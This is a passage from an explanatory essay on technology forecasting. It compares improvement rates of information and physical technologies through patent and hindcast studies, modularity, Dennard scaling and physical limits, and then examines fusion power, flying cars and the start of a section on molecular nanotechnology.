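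That miss matters for software because the equation rises steeply at high centrality. Processor chips, with an average centrality of 0.65, get an estimate of 44%, and computation, at 0.78, gets 102%. None of the thirty fields used to fit the equation is a software field, and none improved faster than 65% a year, so the highest software estimates are far beyond the range where the method could be checked. A rate of 228.8% would mean performance rising almost tenfold every year and nearly nine billionfold in a decade. Software may well improve faster than chips, but these estimates don't establish by how much.

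Patents are also legal documents, and changes in how companies use them can distort the estimates. Barry and colleagues found that the method predicted corn yields well from patents filed before 2008. Seed companies changed their patenting practices that year, and adding later patents spoiled the prediction. Patent data also omit inventions that inventors keep secret or cannot legally patent.

### What happens when forecasters follow the trend

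Even a forecaster who knows a field's own rate will be wrong to some extent. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk around a steady trend:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock. Suppose a price usually falls by 10% a year but one year does not fall at all. An ordinary trend line forecasts that the price will catch up with its earlier path, while the random walk forecasts falls of 10% a year from the current price.

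Forecast errors then come from both the accumulated shocks and the error in estimating μ from a limited number of past years. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the average squared error is roughly proportional to τ + τ²/m. With five past changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. Using sixteen changes instead of five would cut the twenty-year error by about a third.

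Farmer and Lafond tested the model by *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from a past date with only the data available then. They used 53 technologies, including chemicals, household goods, energy sources and computer hardware. From each possible starting year, they used the six latest prices to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The simplest version of the model underestimated the forecast errors. The model matched the data once they allowed one year's shock to carry over partly into the next.

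Forecasts up to eleven years ahead showed no significant tendency to expect too much or too little progress. Over longer spans, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data were thin. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Transistors got cheaper by about 50% a year, with typical yearly deviations of 24 percentage points, while American milk got cheaper by 2% a year, with deviations of about 2 points. A forecast based on a few years of data can therefore miss by more, in either direction, when the technology is improving fast.

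The choice of technologies favours extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster working decades ago could not have known which ones to drop. If early progress in any of the 13 later stopped, extrapolating it would have predicted further improvements too early, and the test excludes such errors.

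With that reservation, extrapolating a steady trend over about a decade is not biased toward forecasts that are too early or too late. If forecasts for one kind of technology are repeatedly too early, the shocks are unlikely to be the cause, since they can speed up progress as well as slow it. More likely, forecasters departed from the trend or the trend itself changed.

Trends can change. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* re-examined six trends that earlier researchers had treated as exponential and found that the doubling times of all six had been shrinking, so extending the old rates would have predicted advances later than they happened. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 23 periods of progress, averaging twenty years, and 18 plateaus in eleven data series, though its researchers identified the plateaus by eye,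 without statistical tests. Extending a trend into a plateau would have predicted advances too early. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of forecasting methods, success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

Even a trend that looks steady may take growing effort to maintain. The OECD cites work by Bloom and colleagues showing that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for half a century while the research effort behind it grew nearly twentyfold. Performance has still tracked time closely. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, compared performance with time and with the number of patents in 28 fields. Time gave a good fit in all of them, and patents in fewer than half. But if research effort stopped growing, time might no longer predict performance well.

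Albright also uses steady trends to explain why Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts did so well. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, he describes a loop in which greater capability allows more complex uses and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute, which sustains the trend. If he is right, computing was easy to forecast because its progress was regular, and a slow field with regular progress should be just as easy. His explanation also conflicts with the idea that people habitually underestimated computing, since he credits the forecasters with following the trend.

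### Solar panels and nuclear power

Solar panels are a physical technology because they make power, and they are the strongest counterexample to the view that physical technologies always disappoint. Farmer and Lafond compared them with coal and nuclear power. After inflation, coal cost about the same in the 2010s as in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled since the first commercial plant opened in 1956. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation.

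Since 1980 the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year. That is fast for a source of energy but ordinary for a manufactured product, and Farmer and Lafond's data show similar rates for polyester fibre and several plastics. Solar is unusual because its price fell for decades while competing fuels hardly got cheaper.

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, underestimated new solar installations year after year in its regular outlooks. In its scenario meant to favour renewable energy, solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond extended solar power's past growth and projected that it would supply 20% of all energy consumption, not just electricity, by 2027.

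The extrapolation was also wrong, but it was too high. In 2024 solar still supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy consumption, so 20% by 2027 is out of reach. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on prices, but here they extrapolated solar use. Unlike a price, which can keep falling by the same percentage for a long time, a market share cannot keep doubling. The agency's forecast of 16% by 2050 still looks much too late.

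A defender of the division between physical and information technologies could argue that solar belongs with information technologies because solar cells, like chips, are semiconductors. Smil lists them among the products that benefited from the revolution in electronics. But panels improved at about a quarter of the rate of chips. Reclassifying solar because it beat expectations would also repeat the fault in Kurzweil's "yet", since no physical technology could then count against the rule.

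According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, while actual costs kept rising. Nuclear and solar power are both physical ways of making electricity and came into use within two years of each other, yet experts expected too much of nuclear power and too little of solar.

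## Engineering reasons why information technology improves faster

The typical information technology improved about four times as fast as the typical physical one. The gap may close if it reflects only which fields happened to be at the frontier, as Crawford suspects. But engineers have offered reasons to think it comes from differences in how strongly a technology's parts affect each other, how its performance changes with size, how close it is to physical limits, and how serious its failures are.

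### Machines whose parts affect each other

In 1989, engineers at Draper Laboratory asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund a study of products that mix mechanics, electronics and optics, such as missile seekers and instant cameras. DARPA told them to "get smart" and design machines the way the chip industry designs chips. One of the engineers, Daniel Whitney, thought this was impossible and later explained why in *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2005).

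DARPA had good reason to envy chip designers, because microprocessors took much less labour to develop than complex mechanical products. By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into full production in three years. An aeroplane with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years, nearly thirty times as much labour. Even a car, with only about 10,000 parts, took 750 to 1,500 people about four years.

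Chip designers save labour through *modularity*, building a system from units they can design and test separately. They perfect a small library of standard elements, such as logic gates, and then connect millions of copies. This works because a gate behaves the same inside a processor as it does alone.

Whitney traces the difference to power. Electricity in a chip carries a signal, and a voltage only has to read as 0 or 1. A five-volt chip treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as a 1, so the next gate removes small disturbances. A jet engine has to deliver power, and its worst disturbances carry about as much power as its useful output. Engineers have to balance the rotor to within 0.01%, or it will explode. Heat, vibration and cracks also spread between parts in ways that engineers didn't design.

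Mechanical parts also affect the parts that drive them. A logic gate draws almost no current from the gate that feeds it, so a designer can connect the two without changing how either behaves. But a propeller resists the turbine that drives it, so engineers have to design the two to match. To isolate the turbine as well as one gate is isolated from the next, they would need a turbine the size of a house driving a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

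Weight is another reason to combine functions. The case of a car's automatic transmission holds the gears in line, keeps the oil in, muffles noise and carries the driving load. According to Whitney's (2006) lecture slides *Constraints*, a modular version would need a frame for the gears and the load, a membrane for the oil and foam for the noise. A single thin casting does all of this in less space, but anyone who changes it to suit one function has to check the others.

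Modularity affects the pace of improvement as well as the cost of the first design. Engineers can add a better logic gate to a design library and then use it in every new chip. But an engineer who replaces one part of a tightly coupled machine may have to build and test another complete machine to find out what else has changed.

Whitney divides technologies by how they use power rather than by their purpose, but the two divisions mostly coincide. Mechanical calculators and typewriters had moving parts, but they used power only to represent information, and electronics replaced them. Electronics has not replaced engines or gearboxes, because their purpose is to deliver power.

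### How performance changes with size

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, turned the argument about coupled parts into an equation for a field's improvement rate:

rate = K × A ÷ d

K, the growth rate of the world's stock of inventive ideas, is the same for every field, but the other two terms differ between fields. The *interaction parameter*, d, is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including that part. The *scaling exponent*, A, measures how strongly performance responds to the size of the part that designers are changing.

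K is a growth rate because inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so a larger stock of ideas allows more combinations. Suppose each idea takes part in one attempted combination a year and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Each attempt uses two ideas, so the stock grows by one-eighth a year.

Interactions between parts slow this growth because a new idea is useful only if it improves the machine as a whole, and a change that disturbs other parts is more likely to make something worse. In the model, the number of useful ideas grows as the total number of ideas raised to the power 1/d, where d is the interaction parameter. If the total grows tenfold, a field with d = 1 gets ten times as many useful ideas. A field with d = 2 gets about 3.2 times as many, and one with d = 6, which Basnet and Magee consider a reasonable upper value, gets only about 1.5 times as many.

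The scaling exponent, A, comes from geometry. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, but its cost grows mainly with its surface area. Capacity per dollar therefore rises in proportion to the furnace's length, so A is 1, and a furnace 10% larger in each dimension gives 10% more capacity per dollar. Transistors improve by shrinking. Making them 10% smaller in each dimension fits about 23% more into the same area and lets each switch about 11% faster. Together these give about 37% more calculation from the same area, so A is about 3 for chips.

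As a hypothetical example, if K is 10% a year, a field with A = 3 and d = 1 improves by 30% a year, while one with A = 1 and d = 3 improves by 3.3%. Inventors in both fields draw on the same ideas and may be equally talented.

The evidence for the equation is suggestive but limited. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and Basnet and Magee attribute a factor of three or four to scaling. Interactions would have to account for the remaining factor of about two. They acknowledge that a rigorous test would need reliable exponents for at least ten technologies, not just two.

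Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the interaction term more fully in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They chose six keywords that signal interactions between parts and counted them in the patents of 27 fields. Improvement rates had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the keyword count, so fields whose patents mentioned interactions more often tended to improve more slowly. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 2 times in 1,000. The inverse count accounts for a little under a third of the variation in improvement rates. Counting words is a crude way to measure how parts interact, so the true relationship may be stronger.

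### Why shrinking transistors helped so much

The engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974 why smaller transistors were better in several ways at once. Their rule, now called *Dennard scaling*, was to reduce the voltage in step with the dimensions. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. If capacitance and voltage both fall by 30%, the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third, of its original value.

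The table gives the effect of making transistors 30% smaller, with and without the reduction in voltage.

| Quantity | Voltage also falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 times | 0.7 times |
| Heat per area at full speed | Unchanged | 2 times |

With the lower voltage, a chip could do almost three times as much calculation without getting hotter. For three decades manufacturers got more transistors, faster transistors and cheaper calculation from the same step, without trading one for another. Few physical technologies offer anything similar; a larger furnace, for example, makes cheaper iron but needs a larger building.

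The reductions in voltage ended in the mid-2000s because transistors leak. A transistor that is switched off still passes a little current, and cutting that current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts of extra voltage at room temperature. Lowering the operating voltage leaves less voltage for suppressing this current, so leakage rises steeply. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage in CMOS, the standard type of chip circuit, grew from about 0.01% of the power used for switching to about 10% as the smallest features shrank from 1,000 to 100 nanometres. The supply voltage of these circuits, once 5 volts, is now about 0.7.

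Once voltage stopped falling, chips packed with smaller transistors would have produced too much heat at full speed. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds, contrary to many forecasts, and used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel. A transistor design called the FinFET later cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but voltages did not resume their old decline.

According to Ho and colleagues, calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, so annual improvement fell from about 59% to 29%. This slowdown is hard to reconcile with Basnet and Magee's equation, in which a field's scaling exponent never changes. If clock speeds stay level, shrinking transistors increases only the number that fit on a chip, and the exponent for chips drops from 3 to 2. A forecaster who relied on the equation in 2000 would have overestimated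 later progress.

### Distance from physical limits

A machine cannot improve beyond what physics allows, and some machines are already close to that point. An aircraft hovers by pushing air downwards, which takes a minimum amount of power however good its engine is. *Aerodynamics of Rotor Blades for Quadrotors* (2016) gives the formula:

P = T^1.5 ÷ √(2 × air density × rotor area)

The thrust, T, has to equal the craft's weight, which is about 9,810 newtons for a mass of 1,000 kg. Air at sea level has a density of about 1.225 kg per cubic metre, so with 10 square metres of rotor the minimum power is 971,600 ÷ 4.95, or about 196 kilowatts. Whitney's figure for a car is 100 kilowatts or more.

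Real rotors need more power than the minimum. According to *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (2021), typical propellers on small craft reach 50% to 70% of the ideal efficiency. At that efficiency, the 1,000 kg craft needs 280 to 390 kilowatts. A perfect rotor would therefore cut the power by at most half, and no later invention could cut it further for a craft of this size and weight.

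Designers can change the craft instead. The power needed to hover falls with the square root of the rotor area, so halving the power takes four times the area, or 40 square metres, which is why helicopters have large rotors. Wings help more, because a craft with wings hovers only to take off and land. *Future Pathways for eVTOLs* (2024), a design study of electric air taxis, allows 60 seconds of hovering per trip.

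Computing has a minimum too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a certain amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the *Landauer limit* is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) simulated a state-of-the-art transistor and found that one switch takes 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, 10,000 to 17,000 times the Landauer limit. Much of that gap can't be closed, because random heat motion would flip bits in a transistor that used energy close to the limit. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly a hundredth of what a switch uses now.

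Switches also account for only a small part of the energy a computation uses. A single multiplication and addition takes thousands of switches and the wiring between them. Fetching the numbers from memory can take more energy than the arithmetic, which is the problem Dettmers emphasised. A full estimate of how much chips can improve therefore has to include wires as well as transistors.

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient chips could become at arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, the least precise kind that AI models commonly use. They assumed that a future transistor would need 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and that each calculation would take 30 to 3,000 switches. They added the energy to charge the wires, using a range of lengths and voltages, and drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule, about 207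 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, after adjusting for the H100's use of 16-bit numbers.

The estimated remaining gain is 207-fold, with a typical error of a factor of five either way, so the range runs from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s, while a 40-fold gain would arrive in the late 2030s. The estimate leaves out unconventional designs, such as reversible circuits, which recover energy instead of releasing it as heat, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

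Other estimates put the limit on efficiency closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a usual estimate of 10⁻¹³ joules per operation as the minimum for conventional chips. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, which would leave room for only a sevenfold gain. But that minimum cannot apply to less precise arithmetic, because Nvidia's 2024 and 2026 chips already use 2.5 to 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit operation, according to peak figures collected in Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Ho and colleagues' ceiling on efficiency is still more than a hundred times higher than the efficiency these figures imply, although chips in real use fall well short of their peak.

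The US Department of Energy aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient within a decade. That requires efficiency to double every 1.5 years, as it did before 2000. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that better digital transistors alone cannot achieve this. They favour analogue circuits, which would replace thousands of switches with a few movements of electric charge.

Chips thus have far more room to improve than rotors, but a physical limit constrains only the quantity it applies to. No open wind turbine can capture more than 59% of the energy in the wind, and large turbines reach three-quarters or more of that limit at peak efficiency. Watts per dollar from wind still improved by about 9% a year, because manufacturers could keep making turbines more cheaply. Solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper, although their efficiency cannot exceed 100%. Closeness to a limit is therefore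 a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on efficiency, speed or weight, but a much weaker reason to distrust a forecast of falling cost.

### The cost of failure

A faulty program usually stops or gives a wrong answer, and the programmer can correct it and run it again, whereas a faulty aircraft may kill everyone on board. Whitney similarly argues that a design error in a chip does not destroy the system, while a machine's side effects can destroy it and threaten lives. Engineers also cannot find every problem with a quick test, because metal fatigue and corrosion depend on time and on flaws too small to detect.

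Safety margins also use up some of the performance that engineers gain. *Future Pathways for eVTOLs* keeps the top and bottom tenths of the battery's charge out of use and assumes that ageing has reduced its capacity by 20%, which leaves about 64% of a new battery's energy. It then reserves enough of that for another thirty minutes of cruising, because an air taxi that runs out of power cannot stop in midair. Chips need less overhead for protection, since a few extra stored bits can be used to detect and correct errors.

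When failed attempts take less time and money, engineers can make more of them. A programmer whose tests take a minute could run 480 in an eight-hour day, while a team that tests one engine a week runs about fifty in a year. Basnet and Magee's equation does not imply that the programmer's field will therefore improve faster. Suppose one field tests every promising idea and another tests only one in a hundred. If the stock of ideas grows by 12% a year, the number tested grows by 12% a year in both. The second field stays behind the first, but it improves at the same percentage rate.

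Cheap failures would raise the rate of improvement only if testing kept getting cheaper, as it does when engineers replace physical tests with simulations on faster computers. Slow testing could also delay the use of ideas, but the model omits this delay because it makes every idea available to everyone at once. Neither Whitney nor Basnet and Magee measured whether fields with cheaper failures improve faster, so this part of the explanation rests on plausibility.

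The harm a failure causes also depends on how people use a technology. Aircraft control software can kill people if it fails, as a cracked turbine can, so its developers cannot experiment as freely as game developers. An engineer testing a small drone with nobody beneath it can risk a crash. A forecast should therefore consider the particular use, since the same AI model could be much easier to test safely as a writing aid than as a driver.

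### Chips as physical machines

Chips are physical too, which is an obvious objection to all four explanations. Whitney accepted this and used it as a test. If power is what ties a machine's parts together, chips should become harder to divide into modules as they use more of it. He called the period from about 1978 to 1990 a golden age, when designers could assemble a chip from library parts without knowing much about electricity. By 2005 heat had become the main obstacle to better chips. Apple's G5 desktop had seven fans, and no laptop version had reached the market. Chip designers had to work with the people who designed the computer's cooling, case and software.

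The prediction has held up since. Whitney wrote that power-processing machines carry kilowatts to gigawatts, and AI chips have now reached the bottom of that range. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's leading chip drew about 1 kilowatt in 2024 and its successor draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The newer chip is not clearly more efficient by itself, and Nvidia's claimed gain comes from faster memory and closer connections across a whole rack of chips. Mamaluy and colleagues likewise argue that large gains now require engineers to design materials, transistors, wiring and circuits together, as engine designers have always had to do with the parts of an engine.

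Even so, computing has not slowed to the pace of engines. The efficiency of graphics processors doubled about every 2.7 years during the period when heat was expected to limit progress. Billions of switches together produce a lot of heat, but each one still handles very little power. Whitney's theory correctly predicts the direction of the change but does not predict its size.

Ease of improvement does not fully explain Moore's law, because sustaining it took many more researchers. Bloom and colleagues found a nearly twentyfold increase in research effort, or about 6% a year. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, each one now contributes about a twentieth as much, and the original workforce would now be increasing the number of transistors per chip by about 2% a year instead of 35%. That is about as slow as the gains in steam turbines that Smil measured. The calculation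 exaggerates, since fewer researchers would also have used up the easy ideas more slowly, but it shows how much of the steady trend depended on adding researchers.

Basnet and Magee argue that research effort does not explain why some fields improve faster than others, because fields with more patents do not tend to improve faster. Effort may still have to grow in every field to keep progress steady, while coupling and scaling determine how much each field improves for a given amount of effort. Basnet and Magee's own model requires growing effort, because growth stalls unless the number of attempts to combine ideas rises with the stock of ideas.

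Research funding could also explain part of the gap. In the loop that Albright described, people found new uses for better chips, and the extra sales could pay for more researchers. An industry whose customers buy about the same amount every year cannot finance twenty times the research. If so, computing's advantage depends partly on its market continuing to grow, and forecasters would have to consider budgets as well as physics.

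### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory fits software poorly. Basnet and Magee include software by treating mathematics as the counterpart of physics, but a program has no transistors to shrink, so it is unclear what its scaling exponent would be. Dennard's rule therefore gives no support to predictions of algorithmic progress, which forecasts of fast AI progress rely on heavily. Modularity does not clearly apply to AI either. Engineers build a processor from tested parts, but training a large neural network adjusts all of its parameters together, and engineers cannot test its parts separately first.

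The model also cannot explain why one field stops improving while others continue. In Basnet and Magee's simulations, growth can stall when inventors run out of basic ideas to combine, and it resumes when science adds a new one. Five basic ideas allow only 31 combinations, while twenty allow more than a million. But all fields share the same stock of ideas, so a shortage should slow all of them at once. Intercontinental travel stopped getting faster while chips kept improving. The explanation must come from outside the model, such as the increase in drag as aircraft approach the speed of sound.

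The theory also cannot yet produce a forecast. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that K is only approximately known, which limits any calculation of a field's rate of improvement from its design. They already knew that chips improved quickly when they worked out why, so their explanation is not a successful prediction.

Coupling, scaling and physical limits explain why information technology improves faster than physical technology, but not why people would expect similar rates from both, or misjudge what a given improvement makes possible. Even a complete theory of improvement rates would therefore not be enough to predict whether forecasters will be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

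## What held back fusion, flying cars and nanotechnology

Different constraints held back fusion power, flying cars and molecular nanotechnology, and the main constraint on fusion has changed since the 1970s. Writers who cite the three as failed forecasts seldom examine what stopped each one. Some people blame physics, while others blame flat energy use, bad institutions or lack of funding.

### Fusion power

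In July 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) planned a demonstration reactor to prove that fusion could supply electricity at a competitive price. The main scenario in ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) had it starting up in 1998. In 1990, a panel of government advisers, FPAC (1990), aimed for a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. The expected wait for a demonstration plant had grown from 22 years to 35, and nobody has built one yet.

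Light nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at high speed. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and even that must reach about 100 million degrees. ERDA noted that every other fuel needs at least five times the temperature. At such temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and contact with a solid wall would cool it. Most researchers therefore use a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls.

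Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, review the conditions a plasma has to meet, which physicists call the Lawson criterion. A plasma with n nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T, in units of energy, holds 3nT of heat per cubic metre. It loses that heat over a time τ, the *energy confinement time*. Each second n²R/4 reactions take place, where R depends on temperature, and each one leaves an energy E in the plasma. The reactions replace the lost heat when

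n × τ ≥ 12T ÷ (R × E)

At about 170 million degrees, the required product of a plasma's density and the time it holds its heat is about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A tokamak plasma has roughly 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than the number of molecules in the same volume of air, so it has to hold its heat for about two seconds.

Researchers track fusion progress with the *triple product*, which is density times temperature times confinement time. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) warns that a high triple product can mislead, because extra density or confinement time cannot make up for a low temperature. One American experiment exceeded 10²¹ in the usual units, enough to break even at 230 million degrees, but its fuel reached only about 30 million degrees.

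Fusion's performance measurements improved quickly for decades. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes "multi-million-fold improvements in confinement" over two decades, beginning with the Soviet tokamak results of the late 1960s. Dean had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan and had reason to be generous. But even if the true gain was only ten-thousandfold, that is about 58% a year, faster than the 41% of Moore's law. The slow improvement typical of physical technologies therefore does not explain why fusion disappointed.

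These records stopped improving in the late 1990s. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in Princeton set the tokamak record for the triple product in 1996. The Joint European Torus in England set the record for *energy gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, in 1997, but its gain of about two-thirds was below break-even. In 2023 the same machine released a record 69 megajoules in one experiment, but with a gain of only 0.37, because its operators were trying for long pulses.

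The only fusion machine to break even, the National Ignition Facility in California, uses lasers. It reached an energy gain of 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025, but these figures leave out the electricity that the lasers waste. In the 2022 experiment, the fuel released 3.15 megajoules while the lasers drew about 422 megajoules from the grid, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). At the same electricity use, a gain of 4.13 would release about 2% of the energy the lasers drew.

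A fusion power plant also has to withstand the neutrons it produces, which carry about 80% of the energy released when deuterium and tritium fuse. They pass through the magnetic field, strike the wall and knock atoms out of place. By a common rule of thumb, each megawatt of neutron power per square metre displaces every atom in a steel wall about ten times a year. The neutrons also make the wall radioactive, so people cannot go in to repair it. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects that a failure inside the chamber could shut a plant for months.

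Tritium is scarce because half of any stock decays in about twelve years. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which can produce tritium when neutrons hit it. But each fusion reaction yields only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the plant also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons. Researchers have bred tritium this way only in the laboratory. ERDA listed both neutron damage and tritium among its problems in 1976, and neither has yet been fully tested in a working reactor.

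The biggest fusion project is ITER, an experimental tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France. Its designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will generate no electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), they originally planned the first plasma for 2018 and in 2016 moved the date to 2025. The current schedule (ITER, 2024) starts research in 2034 and delays tritium use until 2039. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* puts the extra cost at €5 billion. In November 2026 the crew installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites an estimate that assembly is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule.

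Private companies give earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is finishing SPARC, a compact tokamak with a newer kind of superconductor that works in stronger magnetic fields. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field of 12.2 tesla is 2.3 times ITER's, which allows about 28 times the power density.

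Commonwealth Fusion Systems designed SPARC for a gain above 10. Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's blog in August that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" (*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company had earlier aimed for 2025. It has raised $4 billion and expects its first power plant to supply the grid in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

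Helion, another American company, has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. In September, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was quietly hedging on that date. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, expects a pilot plant to produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He thinks early plants will need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century.

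### Flying cars

The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew a flying car, the Aerocar, in 1949. Its driver could fold the wings and tow them, and federal regulators approved the design in 1956. Taylor found too few buyers to start mass production and built only about half a dozen. The Aerocar needed a runway and a trained pilot, whereas forecasters had imagined a car that an ordinary commuter could fly to work.

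Recent forecasts concern electric air taxis, small aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city. In 2017 Uber forecast demonstration flights in 2020 and a commercial service in 2023. It sold the project in 2020, before any paying passenger had flown.

Electric aircraft are short of stored energy. Petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram and a good battery pack about 230. Even after an engine has wasted three-quarters of the petrol's energy, petrol delivers more than ten times as much useful energy for its weight. The range of an electric aircraft in level flight is

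range = usable energy per kg of battery × battery share of weight × efficiency × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ g

Suppose batteries make up 30% of the weight, motors and propellers are 80% efficient, and the wings produce 12 times as much lift as drag. If safety margins and ageing leave 64% of the battery's energy, as in the design study of air taxis described earlier, the range is about 156 kilometres. A thirty-minute reserve at 240 kilometres an hour uses 120 kilometres of that, leaving 36 for the trip before subtracting the energy for take-off and landing.

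Doubling the energy of an air taxi's battery would raise its total range to 311 kilometres and increase its usable range more than fivefold, to 191. Batteries have improved by about 7% a year, so a doubling takes about ten years. Small errors in a battery forecast can therefore make an air taxi look either useless or nearly ready.

Petrol helicopters need no batteries, but noise helped keep them from becoming commuter vehicles. A craft heavy enough to carry people must push down a lot of air to hover, which takes a lot of power and makes its rotors loud. Rotor noise rises with roughly the fifth or sixth power of blade-tip speed, so halving that speed cuts the noise by 15 to 18 decibels, but the craft then needs larger rotors or more blades to stay up. In the 1960s and 1970s New York Airways flew passengers from the roof of a Manhattan skyscraper to the city's airports. Residents complained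 about the noise, and the rooftop service ended for good in 1977, after a helicopter's landing gear collapsed and its rotor killed five people.

The need for skilled pilots also limits flying cars. An American private licence requires at least forty hours of flying, and private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. American motorists suffer about one death per 2.6 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour. Information technology has partly eased the need for skill in flying. Cheap sensors and processors now keep small drones level, so that a child can fly one.

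Proving such a machine safe enough for passengers takes longer. European regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an air taxi happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 500 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers cannot show this by flying, so they have to argue it from the reliability of each part and from tests of how the parts fail together.

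China was the first country to certify an air taxi, a pilotless two-seater made by EHang, in October 2023. It licensed operators to sell flights in March 2025. The aircraft flies about 30 kilometres on a charge and was first used for sightseeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued rules for pilots of such aircraft in October 2024, but by the end of 2025 it had not certified the aircraft of the leading American developers, Joby and Archer. Two German competitors, Lilium and Volocopter, became insolvent in late 2024. Even the successful companies are building taxis with trained operators, which fall well short of the flying cars that forecasters promised.

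### Nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in a 1981 paper and popularised it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Its central machine is the *assembler*, a device about the size of a large virus or small bacterium, with an arm that would hold reactive molecules and press them into place. Drexler called this *mechanosynthesis*. An assembler would control where each reaction happens, whereas chemists ordinarily rely on random collisions between molecules in a flask.

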